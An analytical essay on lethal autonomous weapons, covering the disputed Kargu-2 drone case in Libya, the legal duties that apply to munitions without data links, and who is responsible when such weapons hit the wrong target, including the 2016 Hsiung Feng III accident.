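STM rejected the Panel's description, saying that a human operator carries out the drone's attacks from start to finish. Bode and Watts (2023), on the ICRC's blog, contrasted this with STM's earlier advertising, which had offered "both autonomous and manual modes". STM's chief executive, Özgür Güleryüz, said that an operator presses a button to attack and can cancel at any time before the strike, according to the EurAsian Times.

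İsmail Demir, then head of Turkey's defence procurement agency, also denied the claim, but conceded that "technologically, we can put this capability on the field". TurDef's *Demir Denies UN Report* quotes him as saying that people control the flight to the target as well as the decision to strike. Al-Monitor's Turkish military sources disagreed about the flight, saying that the drones flew to the target area autonomously and operators on the ground then decided whether to strike.

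STM's reply describes how the company intends customers to use the drone. If the drone had an autonomous attack mode in 2020, soldiers in Libya could have switched it on anyway. The earlier advertising is also weak evidence. *Libya’s UAV Strike Should Galvanize Efforts to Do Something About Autonomous Weapons*, a commentary from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, treats contractors' claims of artificial intelligence and denials of autonomy as about equally unreliable.

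The Panel's next report did not settle the matter. The UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2022) revisited earlier periods, added 26 arms transfers it had not reported before, and assigned responsibility for two cases it had left open, but the report's main discussions of arms transfers and of violations of the law of armed conflict do not mention the Kargu-2.

### Evidence that an autonomous Kargu-2 killed somebody

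The Panel used the phrase "significant casualties" in paragraph 64 but never wrote that a Kargu-2 had killed anyone. Many readers took the phrase to mean people killed by autonomous weapons. Live Science reported that Zachary Kallenborn, an American researcher on drone warfare, had drawn this inference. The Verge wrote that Haftar's forces had suffered the casualties, in an article reproduced in Rešlová's *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a teaching case for the ICRC's online casebook.

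In the Panel's text, the casualties are Pantsir air-defence systems. One sentence ends with the Pantsirs, and the next begins "These suffered significant casualties, even when used in a passive electro-optical role". That role means tracking aircraft by camera with the radar off, which describes an air-defence system, not infantry. Some Pantsir crews may well have died, but the Panel attributed the losses to a combination of piloted drones and autonomous weapons, without saying which destroyed what.

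The government's forces were also firing howitzers and rocket launchers. Jack McDonald, a lecturer in war studies at King's College London, pointed out that this makes it even harder to attribute casualties to any one weapon. To show that an autonomous Kargu-2 had killed a person, an investigator would need to connect a particular death to a particular drone and show that the drone itself had selected the target, but the Panel published no evidence of either.

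### Kallenborn and the sceptics

Kallenborn brought the passage to wide attention in May 2021 with an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, *Was a flying killer robot used in Libya? Quite possibly*. "If anyone was killed in an autonomous attack", he wrote, it would probably be the first known case of its kind (quoted by Connecticut Public, 2021). He later said that the Panel's wording "heavily implies" the use of machine-learning systems in the attack. But he also told his university, in *Autonomous weapons aren’t science fiction* (George Mason University, 2021), that only the existence of the drone's autonomous mode was certain, and that it was unclear whether anyone had used it against people.

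McDonald agreed that soldiers could use the Kargu-2 autonomously. "But we don't necessarily know if it was", he told The Verge. He and Kallenborn disagreed less than the headlines suggested, since neither thought the Panel had proved its claim. They differed over how much weight to give an unexplained sentence from an expert body. The sentence deserves some weight, because the Panel had access to confidential military sources. But without knowing whether any of those sources had seen the drones in use, an outsider can't say that autonomous attacks were more likely than not.

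Ulrike Franke of the European Council on Foreign Relations doubted that the case would be new even if the Panel was right. In the New York Times article *A.I. Drone May Have Acted on Its Own in Attacking Fighters*, archived by News Sniffer, she noted that armies had used loitering munitions in several other conflicts and that people already knew they were "quite autonomous".

Kallenborn answered that the sensor makes a difference. A Harpy homes on radar signals, which a child walking down the street does not emit, but a drone that recognises people in video might mistake the child for a soldier. This concern applies to the Kargu-2, which STM had advertised as effective against moving targets including a "vehicle, person etc." How often its software made such mistakes in Libya is unknown.

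UNIDIR's commentary fell between these views. According to the commentary, the drones could probably identify moving objects in video, and perhaps tell people from cars, but could not rank objectives or make decisions based on legal principles. If they only locked on to objects and followed them, they were closer to heat-seeking missiles. The commentary also described the operators' programming of the mission as a form of human control. It described frequent errors as likely in a setting as complex as a retreat, and the drone's use as a sign that some forces will not wait until such technology is reliable.

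### Why outsiders can rarely tell which mode was on

A Kargu-2 looks the same from the ground whether an operator is controlling it or it is attacking by itself. Witnesses can therefore report that it circled and dived, but not whether an operator commanded the dive.

Wreckage does little to show whether a drone attacked autonomously or under an operator's control. A drone that can do both carries a radio for operator control and recognition software for autonomous attacks on every flight. Suppose an investigator thinks there is a 30% chance that a drone attacked autonomously, and then finds its camera, radio and computer in the rubble. The chance is still 30%, because these parts would be there after either kind of attack.

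The Molniya drones that struck Zaporizhzhia in 2026 had no antennas for contacting an operator, so their wreckage ruled out live control. That reasoning doesn't apply to a drone with a working radio. Investigators who recover its software may learn that it can recognise people, but not whether its operator had enabled that function. A drone of the same model bought later may also run different software from the one used in the attack.

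Radio recordings can narrow the possibilities. If receivers close enough to detect a drone's signals picked up nothing during its last minute, nobody was steering it by radio then. But an operator might have marked the target before the signal stopped, as Ukrainian pilots do. If the receivers did pick up video, the operator may have been choosing the target or only watching the drone choose it.

The best evidence would be a log of the mission that recorded the mode, the operator's commands and when the drone accepted a target. The explosion may destroy any copy on board. The attacking force would hold any copy at the control station, and the crew who could explain it work for that force. Even if a person did choose the target, the force may have good reasons to keep the log and the crew's account secret, such as hiding a broken embargo or protecting its tactics.

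The Libyan case remains unresolved because the Panel had no power to make Turkey hand over records, and because the claim became widely known more than a year after the offensive began.

### How the Panel's phrase spread

Writers repeating the Panel's wording dropped some of its qualifications. Axios' *The age of killer robots may have already begun* (2021) opened by stating flatly that a drone able to select its own targets had "attacked soldiers", although it later said that nobody knew whether any had died. Stop Killer Robots' *Response to report of killer robots in Libya* quoted the Panel as writing that fighters were "remotely engaged…by autonomous weapons systems". The quotation omits "the unmanned combat aerial vehicles or", which left open the possibility that piloted drones had carried out the attacks. The response called the Panel's report the first UN report to note the use of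 autonomous weapons.

Hitoshi Nasu, a professor of international law, argued in the Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021) that the dispute over the first death was misguided. Nasu thought it more important to ask whether such a drone could recognise a retreating fighter who was wounded or trying to surrender. That question matters for any future use of the drone, whichever mode its operators chose in Libya.

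Even careful writers have reported that the Kargu-2 attacked without a data link, when the Panel described only its ability to do so. In 2026, Just Security called the Libyan case a "potential" use of autonomous weapons and noted STM's denial, but it also described the Kargu-2 as having engaged convoys and retreating forces "without data connectivity". The Panel had written "without requiring data connectivity", which leaves open whether an operator was connected to the drone when it attacked.

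## The law of attack and a weapon that cannot be called back

The argument over the Kargu-2 is mostly about facts. But even if a recovered log proved that one of the drones had chosen and attacked a soldier without a link to its operator, lawyers would still disagree about whether the missing link made the attack unlawful. Foulkes (2026), in *Killer robots*, reported in November that talks in Geneva had failed to produce binding rules on autonomous weapons, so the answer has to come from older law.

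### Torpedoes that miss and submunitions that disable themselves

Hague Convention VIII, a 1907 treaty mainly about naval mines, also forbids "torpedoes which do not become harmless when they have missed their mark", in the text published by the U.S. State Department. A crew in 1907 could not steer or recall a torpedo after firing it. The drafters accepted that and required only that the danger end if the torpedo missed. A designer can meet this rule without a data link, for instance by making the torpedo flood and sink at the end of its run.

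The same article requires unanchored contact mines, which drift and explode when a ship touches them, to become harmless within one hour after the person who laid them stops controlling them. The Harpy NG, by comparison, is a newer version of Harpy that can stay in the air for up to nine hours, according to an article quoted by Jensen (2020), in *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict*. The one-hour limit does not bind Harpy's users, because the treaty covers only weapons at sea, but it shows that states have previously limited how long a weapon may stay dangerous after people lose control of it.

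The rule that a torpedo must become harmless once it has missed its "mark" is hard to apply to homing torpedoes. A torpedo that runs straight has missed once it passes the ship. A FIDO homing torpedo that loses one submarine may circle and detect another, so whether it has missed depends on what counts as its mark. If the mark was the submarine the aircrew saw, the torpedo has missed and should be harmless, but if it was any submarine within reach, the torpedo has not missed until its battery runs out.

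The treaty has little direct legal force. *1907 Hague Convention VIII*, an article on its history, concludes that the treaty has never strictly applied in any war since 1907, probably in part because it binds the parties to a war only if all of them have joined it. The article also concludes that the treaty has influenced the customary law on sea mines.

The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions comes closer to the munitions in dispute today. It bans weapons that scatter explosive submunitions, but Article 2(2)(c) exempts a weapon that meets five conditions. It must contain fewer than ten submunitions, and each must weigh more than four kilograms, be designed to detect and engage a single target object, and have both an electronic self-destruct mechanism and an electronic self-deactivating feature. A weapon that meets only four is still banned, as the Cluster Munition Coalition's *What is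 a cluster bomb?* explains. A shell with ten submunitions would therefore be illegal for the treaty's parties, however well each one recognised tanks. The SMArt 155 and BONUS shells release two each, and governments generally regard them as exempt.

The exemption's stated purpose is to avoid indiscriminate effects over an area and the risks from unexploded submunitions. The states that wrote it treated a submunition that picks out one vehicle as less dangerous than one that explodes wherever it lands, but this does not necessarily amount to approval of weapons that choose their own targets. A "target object" could be a tank or a bus, and the rest of the law of armed conflict still applies to an exempt weapon. The exemption is fair evidence that states do not object to a weapon merely because it lacks a data link. But these submunitions search only while they fall, so the exemption is poor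 evidence of how states view a drone that searches for hours.

### The argument from the duty to cancel

The most direct legal objection to a munition without a link starts from Article 57(2)(b) of Additional Protocol I. Set out in full, it runs:

1. If it turns out that the target is not military or has special protection, or that the expected civilian harm would be excessive, the attacker has to call off the attack or suspend it.
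2. Once a munition without a link is in flight, nobody can cancel or suspend its attack.
3. An attacker may not use a weapon that makes it impossible to carry out this duty.
4. Using a munition without a link is therefore unlawful.

The conclusion depends on the third step, which has the least support in the treaty. Article 57(2)(b) requires attackers to cancel or suspend an attack if certain facts become apparent, but it does not require them to keep the ability to stop every attack until impact.

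If attackers had to keep the ability to cancel an attack after launch, artillery would be unlawful. Jensen, an American law professor, accepts that nobody can cancel some attacks once they have begun, such as a missile launch or a cannon shot. He quotes Horowitz and Scharre, who trace the problem back to thrown rocks. On his reading, the attacker must keep checking until launch and call off the attack if it becomes unlawful in that time. This reading is more plausible than one that requires control after launch, because the states that negotiated the Protocol in the 1970s all relied on artillery and are unlikely to have outlawed it in a subparagraph on precautions.

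The duty to cancel an attack also depends on what "becomes apparent", and to whom. If a bus stops beside the radar truck while a surveillance drone is overhead, the danger is apparent to the drone's operator. On a literal reading, no duty to cancel arises if nobody is watching, which would give armies a reason not to monitor their targets.

Other parts of Article 57 remove most of this incentive. Attackers must do everything feasible to verify the target. Schmitt and Thurnher, two lawyers then at the US Naval War College, say in *Out of the Loop* (2013) that this means making full use of any sensors, on the weapon or elsewhere, that would make identification more reliable. Their example is sending a drone to narrow down where enemy forces are before launching an autonomous weapon. An army that has a drone available cannot lawfully leave it on the ground to avoid learning about the bus. It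 may keep the drone on the ground if better identification does not justify the risk to the drone, or if the drone is needed more elsewhere.

A munition can call off its own attack, so the second step of the argument is not quite right either. Jensen writes that all autonomous weapons must be able to cancel or suspend an attack, using evidence they receive from outside or develop themselves. A weapon without a link could meet that requirement with its own sensors. For example, a drone with a camera might break off when it detects people around a tank. A Harpy could not break off for the bus, because its seeker detects only the radar's signal.

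Jensen therefore asks more of autonomous weapons than of missiles and shells, but supports this with an example that does not fit well. Operators who have prepared a cyber attack monitor the target network while they wait for approval, and must report any important change to the commander. This shows what people must do before launch, which nobody disputes. A better reason for the stricter rule is that a gunner chooses a shell's target before firing, while a munition that selects its own target does so after launch, so its designers can program it to reject a target.

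### Longer flights and the choice of a linked weapon

A shell usually lands within a minute or two, but during a nine-hour flight a village can fill with refugees or an enemy unit can surrender. Schmitt and Thurnher, who defend autonomous weapons in general, accept that the longer ago a person last programmed the weapon, the greater the risk of results the commander did not anticipate, and the less reasonable it generally becomes to use it. Their example is a study of how people usually move around an area, which is programmed into the weapon but may be out of date by the time of the strike. Commanders who know that jamming will cut the link should expect launch to be their last chance to judge the attack.

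Article 57 also requires "constant care" to spare civilians in all military operations. Jensen reports that the *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, a non-binding expert statement of the law on cyber operations, interprets "constant" as requiring awareness of the situation throughout an operation. If the same applies to a munition in flight, a long unobserved flight is harder to justify than a short one. But the manual is about cyber operations, and being aware of a danger does not enable anyone to stop the munition.

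Chris Jenks and Rain Liivoja, two other lawyers quoted by Jensen, think the duty of constant care means that an autonomous aircraft that loses contact with its operator should not crash into civilian objects. By the same reasoning, what a munition does after losing its link is a legal matter as well as a technical one. A force that sets its drones to look for any target once they are jammed has more to justify than one that sets them to come down in an empty field.

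The duty to choose weapons that limit civilian harm is the strongest legal reason to prefer a weapon with a data link. Schmitt and Thurnher call this duty the key to the whole controversy. They argue that an attacker may not use an autonomous weapon if a readily available human-controlled weapon is just as likely to succeed, does not put its operator at significant risk, and would probably harm fewer civilians.

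Suppose a battery is attacking a launcher near a farm and has two loitering munitions with the same warhead and range, but only one has a working video link. If there is no jamming and the operator could use the link to delay the strike until a tractor had passed, the battery would have to choose the munition with the link.

Jamming changes the comparison because a linked munition that loses its link may miss. CSIS reported much higher success rates for drones with guidance over the last stretch, but that guidance follows a target a pilot has already marked. A commander in Ukraine could not use those figures to justify letting a munition search for its own target. A commander who can mark the target before the jamming starts, or use a drone with a fibre-optic cable, can still let a person choose the target. Under the duty to limit harm, that option would be preferable to an open search unless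 it was less likely to succeed or more dangerous for the crew.

A data link to the operator does not always reduce the harm. Schmitt and Thurnher recall that American fighter pilots flew close to two US Army helicopters over Iraq in 1994, looked at them, mistook them for Iraqi helicopters and shot them down. In 1988, the crew of the warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner that they believed was descending to attack, although the ship's computers correctly showed it climbing. So a commander has to compare the harm each weapon would probably do, and a link matters only to the extent that it would reduce that harm.

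This duty covers only available weapons, so an army that has bought only munitions without data links has little to choose from. Article 57 governs how commanders use their stocks and has much less effect on what ministries buy.

### Twenty seconds at a tank and two hours beside a road

A gunner sees a tank beside a road and fires a missile that will reach it in 20 seconds. Another crew launches a munition that will search for tanks for two hours along a road that civilians also use. Neither weapon has a data link, so in both cases people make their last decision at launch.

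Article 51(4) forbids indiscriminate attacks. These include attacks not directed at a specific military objective, and attacks with weapons that cannot be directed at one or whose effects cannot be limited as the law requires. The gunner can comply with little difficulty. Whether the crew can comply depends on how well the munition can tell tanks from other vehicles and on what else uses the road.

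Schmitt and Thurnher argue that even a weapon that cannot distinguish soldiers from civilians can be lawful where there are no civilians, such as against tanks in a remote desert or warships far from shipping routes. They compare such a weapon to the inaccurate Scud missiles Iraq launched in 1991, which Iraq could lawfully have fired at troops in open desert but not at cities. They give a road with mixed military and civilian traffic as an example of where using such a weapon may be unlawful. They add that the weapon must have geographical limits, and arguably time limits too, because few places stay free of civilians.

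A rough calculation shows where the extra danger of the long search comes from. Suppose a civilian vehicle passes every ten minutes on average, at random times, and takes 30 seconds to cross the stretch of road that an explosion could reach. The gunner fires when that stretch is empty. The chance that a vehicle enters it within 20 seconds is:

1 − e^(−20/600) ≈ 3.3%

When the searching munition finds a tank, nobody has checked the road. The chance that at least one vehicle is on the stretch at that moment is:

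1 − e^(−30/600) ≈ 4.9%

So if both weapons attack a real tank, the long search is only slightly more dangerous to passing traffic. Mistaken identity is a much larger problem. About 12 civilian vehicles pass in two hours. If the software has a 2% chance of mistaking each one for a tank, the chance that it attacks one of them is 1 − 0.98¹² ≈ 22%. The gunner's missile carries no comparable risk as long as it keeps following the tank the gunner chose.

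| Case | Civilian vehicle close by when a real tank is hit | Munition attacks a civilian vehicle by mistake |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20-second flight at a visible tank | 3.3% | No search for other vehicles |
| Two-hour search, one vehicle every ten minutes | 4.9% | 22% |
| Two-hour search, one vehicle every minute | 39% | 91% |

The 22% and 91% assume that the munition finds no real tank during the two hours. If it found one after ten minutes, it would have examined only one or two other vehicles. The 2% is invented. Real errors are also unlikely to be independent, since software that mistakes one milk tanker for a tank will probably mistake the next one too.

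The last row shows what happens if people start to flee along the road after launch. The crew's forecast may have been reasonable for the traffic they expected. Schmitt and Thurnher mention reports of displaced civilians as a reason to change an autonomous weapon's settings in flight, but nobody can do that without a link.

Proportionality under Article 51(5)(b) also depends on a forecast. Schmitt and Thurnher imagine an attacker who reasonably expects five civilian deaths but unpredictably causes fifteen. The attack complies with the rule if five deaths would not have been excessive. Likewise, the gunner has probably acted lawfully even if a car drives into the explosion.

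The crew of the searching munition must forecast the harm from any strike it might make. Schmitt and Thurnher suggest that people could set a limit in advance, so that the munition does not attack if the estimated number of civilians harmed exceeds it. They think it would generally be reasonable in an intense war to count one enemy tank as worth one civilian life. Such a limit works only if the munition can estimate how many civilians are nearby, and a seeker that detects only radar signals cannot do this.

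The military advantage of an attack is also hard to judge before launch. Destroying a tank that is firing on friendly troops is worth more than destroying one far behind the front. Schmitt and Thurnher conclude that the limit on civilian harm must be either very conservative or adjustable. Without a data link, nobody can adjust it after launch, so it has to be very conservative.

### How long before the strike people may judge

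Schmitt and Thurnher see the commander's order to use the weapon as the decisive moment. They argue that people still make every judgement the law requires, but earlier than usual, and that the law may not hold an autonomous weapon to a stricter standard than one that a person operates. A court would ask whether a reasonable commander would have launched the autonomous weapon, given its limits and the surroundings.

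The ICRC interprets the same rules more strictly, holding that the people who plan, decide on and carry out attacks must make judgements specific to the context. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI 2023) discussed the question with 27 legal experts and compared the positions of states. It found that the stricter reading assumes these judgements must be "reasonably temporally proximate to an attack". The United States and Britain disagree, holding that people may make them further in advance if the technology and the circumstances allow it. Neither view specifies a number of minutes or hours.

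According to SIPRI's *Autonomous weapon systems and international humanitarian law* (2021), both camps expect the user to foresee whether a weapon could have unlawful effects. Those who think software can never weigh proportionality conclude that the user must weigh it before the attack, so they also accept a judgement made before launch. The camps still disagree about how a long delay affects that judgement. Schmitt and Thurnher treat it as one reason among several to call a launch unreasonable, while on the stricter reading a judgement can become too old to count at all.

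The text of Article 57 supports Schmitt and Thurnher, since it sets no time limit. Their optimism about the technology is less convincing. They wrote in 2013 that no autonomous weapons had "even left the drawing board", although Harpy was by then about twenty years old. They also describe sensors that can detect what an object is made of, how it is powered and what it is transmitting, but Ukrainian investigators found little more than a camera and a computer in the Molniya drones that struck Zaporizhzhia. A reasonable commander who knew this would launch such a drone in far fewer places than Schmitt and Thurnher's general conclusion suggests.

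The two SIPRI reports describe what states and experts think without arguing for one side, and they are good evidence that the law is unsettled. But the expert workshop in November 2022 had a limited range of participants, because SIPRI held it in English and some smaller governments could not send a legal adviser.

The lack of a data link also matters when it is unclear whether a person is a civilian. In such cases, the Protocol requires attackers to presume that the person is. Schmitt and Thurnher think that engineers could program a weapon to hold fire at a set level of doubt, and that this level could be higher on an active battlefield than in a quiet area. Most of the experts at SIPRI's workshop accepted such programming as an extra safeguard but not as a replacement for human judgement. A linked weapon that reaches the set level can get guidance from an operator. A munition without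 a link can only attack or break off, so its makers have to decide beforehand how much doubt is acceptable in an attack.

### One launch and several possible targets

A munition on a two-hour search may come across many tanks, and the crew make a single decision that covers all of them. Article 51(5)(a) restricts a similar practice by prohibiting attackers from bombarding several clearly separate military objectives as if they were one, when those objectives are in a town or another place with a similar concentration of civilians.

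The rule is meant to prevent area bombing, which destroys the homes between the objectives. That reason applies only in part to a munition that dives on one tank and leaves the rest of the town standing. The rule does not apply at all in open country with few civilians.

SIPRI asks whether the rule requires a user to approve each target when sending an autonomous weapon against several separate targets in one mission, or whether one launch may cover several targets that belong to a larger, identifiable objective. It leaves the question open. If an air-defence battery counts as one objective, a crew could send a Harpy into a city to attack any of the battery's three radars. If the user has to approve each target, they could not, because they have no way to approve the Harpy's choice after launch.

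Some states go further and treat an area of heavy fighting as a "kill box", in which they presume that anyone or anything is a lawful target. Other states and many civil society groups reject this. The experts SIPRI consulted thought the kind of target mattered a great deal. A munition can recognise a tank by its shape, and a tank is military by nature. A school is military only while soldiers use it, for instance as a headquarters, which its shape doesn't show. The ICRC would therefore limit autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature.

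When one decision covers many targets, the average expected harm can also be acceptable even if the harm from one of the possible strikes would not be. Suppose a search area contains ten tanks. Nine stand in empty fields, and a strike on the tenth would kill all five civilians in the house beside it. If the munition is equally likely to pick any of the ten, the expected number of civilian deaths is 5 × 1/10 = 0.5. That is below the limit of one civilian per tank that Schmitt and Thurnher consider reasonable, but a strike on the tenth tank would kill five. Whether the crew may rely on the average depends on whether the law treats the launch or the dive as "the attack".

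### When the attack begins and ends

The Protocol defines attacks as acts of violence against the adversary, but does not specify when one begins or ends. The same question has long existed for mines, where the attack might begin when a soldier lays the mine or when a vehicle approaches it. SIPRI says lawyers could look either for the moment when the weapon directly endangers somebody or for the human act that sets off the attack.

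Even direct danger could begin at several points. With a munition that selects its own targets, the danger might begin when the munition is switched on and starts comparing what it detects with its list of targets, when it identifies a possible target, or only when it selects one.

Suppose the crew launch at 10:00, the munition starts searching at 10:20, and at 11:10 it selects the tank beside the house, which it hits a minute later. If the attack began at 10:00, the crew can argue that they expected half a death on average and that this was not excessive. But the duty to cancel the attack then lasts 71 minutes, and nobody can carry it out during that time.

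If the attack began at 11:10, the forecast has to be about this tank and this house, and no person can make that forecast. The crew would have launched a munition knowing it might begin an attack they would have considered excessive, which is hard to reconcile with their duty to take precautions.

Launch seems the more natural starting point, because Article 57 places its main duties on "those who plan or decide upon an attack", and nobody decides anything after launch. A 1996 protocol on mines offers some support for this reading, since it copies part of Article 51 but bans the "indiscriminate use" of mines where the original bans indiscriminate attacks. SIPRI suggests that the drafters may have regarded using a mine as equivalent to attacking with it. Whichever starting point a court chose, the crew could protect themselves by drawing the search area to exclude the house or by setting the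 munition to stay away from buildings.

The point at which an attack ends matters when a munition loses its target and looks for another. The Exocets that sank Atlantic Conveyor may have done so. If the attack on the carrier ended when they lost it, they began a new attack, on a container ship, which no pilot had decided to make. If the same attack continued, the pilots' original decision covered a ship they had not meant to sink. The drafters of 1907 avoided this problem for torpedoes by requiring them to become harmless once they missed.

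### What a weapons review has to test

Schmitt and Thurnher think very few autonomous weapons would fail an Article 36 review, the legal check on a new weapon, for every use. A weapon is unlawful in itself only if, given its intended use, an attacker could not use it discriminately in any situation. They would reject an anti-personnel weapon meant for cities if it could not distinguish civilians from fighters, but might accept the same weapon for places without civilians. For most munitions without a data link, the useful result of a review is therefore a list of conditions on where they may be used, such as in open sea but not in busy straits.

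Jensen relies heavily on these reviews. A review would have to test whether an autonomous weapon can distinguish lawful targets, cancel or suspend an attack, and choose the target that endangers civilians least when several would give a similar advantage. States would have to repeat the review if the weapon's software changed or learned during use.

Without a link, no operator can compensate for a fault in flight, so the tests have to cover behaviour that a review of a linked weapon could treat more lightly. Testers need to know whether the munition stays inside its search area when jamming blocks satellite navigation, since small errors in its own measurements add up over a long flight. They also need to know what it does when its target disappears, and how reliably it disarms or destroys itself when its time limit expires. They should check that an ordinary crew can understand the settings,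 which are the crew's only control over the munition after launch.

Testers have most difficulty establishing how often the munition accepts a civilian object as a target. A trial on a range with ten tanks measures how often it finds tanks, but not how often it mistakes a milk tanker for one. To show with 95% confidence that the software mistakes fewer than 1% of civilian vehicles for targets, testers would need 299 trials on such vehicles without a mistake, because 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 5%.

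Even an error rate of 1% per vehicle might be too high for a long search, because a munition that examined 12 civilian vehicles would have an 11% chance of attacking at least one. Getting that chance below 1% would require an error rate of about 0.08% per vehicle, and showing that would take roughly 3,600 trials without a mistake. The law does not set any of these figures, and the calculation assumes that the trials resemble the places where crews will use the munition. Simulations can supply thousands of trials cheaply, but they may leave out the mud, snow and camouflage that confuse real sensors.

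According to SIPRI, lawful use of an autonomous weapon arguably requires that people can reliably foresee its effects, manage its operation so that it follows the rules on attack, and trace what it did back to the individuals involved. For a munition without a data link, people have to do all the managing before launch, by setting the area, time limit and kinds of target. Tracing is difficult if the only record of what the munition detected was on board when it exploded.

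Jensen concedes that states do not always carry out these reviews as strictly as they should. Reviewers also assess the uses that officials expect. Even if reviewers properly approve a munition for open desert, a crew that later launches it along a busy road must still comply with Articles 51 and 57.

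## Who answers when the munition hits the wrong target

If a crew ignores the conditions of a weapons review and the munition hits a bus, the crew are the obvious people to blame, but blame is harder to assign if they obeyed every condition. Designers, reviewers, commanders and operators all made decisions that led to the strike, and the lack of a data link changed what each of them decided.

### Decisions before launch

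| Person | Munition with a working data link | Munition without a data link |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Designer | What the operator can see, how the operator can abort, and what happens if the link fails | Every condition under which the munition breaks off an attack, since nobody else can stop it |
| Weapons reviewer | Whether an ordinary operator can recognise a wrong target and stop the attack in time | Where and for how long crews may use the munition, given what its seeker accepts as a target |
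| Commander | Which target or area to attack, with the option of changing the order during the flight | The type of target, the area and the time limit, all before launch |
| Operator | When to launch, whether to correct the course, and whether to abort | Whether the settings are right and whether to launch |

Take the radar truck and the bus that stops beside it a minute after launch. If the operator had a link and a live picture, investigators would first ask whether the operator saw the bus, had time to turn the munition away, and tried to. Without a link, the operator could not have turned it away. Investigators would instead ask whether the commander had reason to expect buses on that road, whether the reviewer had warned that the seeker cannot detect vehicles near a radar, and whether the designer had told the reviewer.

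Responsibility therefore moves to earlier decisions, and usually to more senior people. This can help, because a commander with an hour to study the traffic on a road can judge the danger better than an operator with three seconds of shaky video. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for cases in which the person closest to an automated system takes the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent. An operator who supervises ten linked munitions at once could easily end up in that position.

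But early decisions are also more general. The designer had never heard of the road, the reviewer approved the munition for a type of terrain, and the commander approved an area. None of them decided to attack a bus, and each can blame someone else's mistake.

### The Hsiung Feng III accident

On 1 July 2016, a Taiwanese warship in harbour launched an anti-ship missile by mistake and killed a fisherman. Because this happened in peacetime, the law of armed conflict did not apply, and Taiwanese courts tried the crew under domestic law. The case is still useful because investigators traced the decisions of a dozen people in unusual detail.

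The Hsiung Feng III missile flies to a set position at supersonic speed and then searches for a ship with its own radar. The corvette Chin Chiang carried four of them. That morning its crew were preparing to simulate an attack in a graded exercise. The fullest account comes from Taiwan's Control Yuan, the branch of government that investigates officials.

A Hsiung Feng III can launch only if a plug connects it to the firing circuit. The crew had installed test sets, which prevent a real launch, at two of the four missile positions. The manual and a notice at the console prohibited plugging in a live missile unless the crew meant to fire it. The chief petty officer who supervised the missile crew believed that the inspection required all four missiles to be ready, so he requested four plugs, and the weapons officer agreed. The crew removed the plugs during a repair to the console, but the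 petty officer who operated the missiles found them and put all four back.

The supervisor set the console to combat mode to test the circuits, told the petty officer to enter two simulated targets, and left the room for five to seven minutes. The petty officer practised the launch procedure alone. He did not notice that the screen showed two live missiles, one of them ready to fire. That missile launched at 8:15.

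He pressed "cancel" on the console, but the missile flew on. If it had been able to receive an abort command, he would have had about two minutes to send one. According to the Taipei Times, the missile "automatically searched for a target" near the Penghu islands, about 75 kilometres away. It tore through the fishing boat Hsiang Li Sheng, killing the captain, Huang Wen-chung, and injuring his son and two migrant workers.

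Nobody had selected the boat. The target was simulated, but its position was a real location at sea, so any vessel the seeker found there would be the wrong target.

In September 2017, the Kaohsiung District Court convicted three crew members of negligence causing death while on duty, according to the South China Morning Post's *Taiwan navy officers jailed over deadly missile accident*.

| Person | Fault | Sentence |
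| --- | --- | --- |
| Petty officer at the console | Pressed the launch button without noticing that the missile was live | 18 months |
| Supervisor | Had plugs connected to live missiles, overlooked the combat mode and left the room | 2 years, later reduced to 21 months |
| Weapons officer | Handed over four plugs when the test needed only two | 14 months |

The man who pressed the button received a shorter sentence than his supervisor, who was out of the room. The judge said the supervisor's negligence was more severe and that he refused to admit any wrongdoing, according to the Taipei Times. In June 2018, the High Court upheld two of the sentences and reduced the third (Focus Taiwan's *Officer receives reduced sentence in accidental missile launch appeal*).

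The Control Yuan looked further up the chain of command and impeached nine more people, including the ship's captain, a rear admiral and an examiner. The captain had not yet been in command for the three months that the rules required before such an exercise. An officer at fleet command had noticed this and removed the ship from the list, but somebody then sent out the wrong version. The crew's supervisor testified that they had plugged in live missiles for this inspection three years in a row, and witnesses from two ships said that the examiner had never objected. The examiner said he had always enforced the rule, but the investigators did not believe him.

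The equipment also contributed. After a restart, the console returned to its previous mode, so an operator could be in combat mode without having chosen it. Chen's *MND explains cause of missile incident* reports that a vice admiral also blamed ambiguous instructions and said the navy would have the missile system redesigned to prevent accidental launches. All twelve people convicted or impeached worked for the navy, and none for the missile's designer. The state also paid Huang's family more than NT$30 million, then about US$990,000.

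The accident is good evidence that a court can find people at fault even when nobody could stop the missile and its seeker selected the victim. But the case was easy in one respect, because nobody had meant to launch anything and the court could convict the crew for the launch alone. In war, crews usually mean to launch, and the only mistake may be in what the munition hits.

### Sparrow's responsibility gap

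The best-known argument that nobody can answer for such mistakes comes from Robert Sparrow's *Killer Robots* (2007), a paper by an Australian philosopher. It runs roughly as follows:

1. A side fights justly only if there is somebody whom others can justly hold responsible for the deaths it causes.
2. If an autonomous weapon does something that would normally be a war crime, the candidates are the people who designed or programmed it, the commander who ordered its use, and the machine itself.
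3. The designers are not responsible, because they built the weapon to act independently of them.
4. The commander is not responsible, because the weapon chose whom to kill.
5. The machine is not responsible, because nobody can meaningfully blame or punish it.
6. Nobody is responsible, so it is unethical to use such weapons in war.

The argument does not apply to a missile aimed at a chosen target, because the fourth step is then false. If a Javelin gunner's target turns out to be a bus, either the gunner or whoever reported it as a tank made the mistake. If the seeker loses the tank and drifts on to a bus, the accident resembles one caused by a faulty shell.

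The argument also probably does not apply to a Harpy, although a Harpy selects its own target. Sparrow had in mind a machine that acts for its own reasons and does something that would get a human soldier charged with a war crime. A Harpy has no reasons, and its crew decides which signals it should attack, where and for how long. The crew is responsible for what follows in much the same way as someone who sets a trap.

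Drones with recognition software come closer to Sparrow's case. If the software mistakes a milk tanker for a tank, nobody programmed that mistake, and the developers may be unable to explain it. Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025) raises this "black box" problem as an obstacle to assigning responsibility. But people can be responsible for taking a risk without being able to explain the failure. A driver who takes a car with bad brakes through a town is responsible for the risk even without knowing which part will break. If tests showed that the software often mistakes lorries for tanks, the commander who sent the drone along a busy road took that risk. If nobody tested the software, whoever approved it took a risk too.

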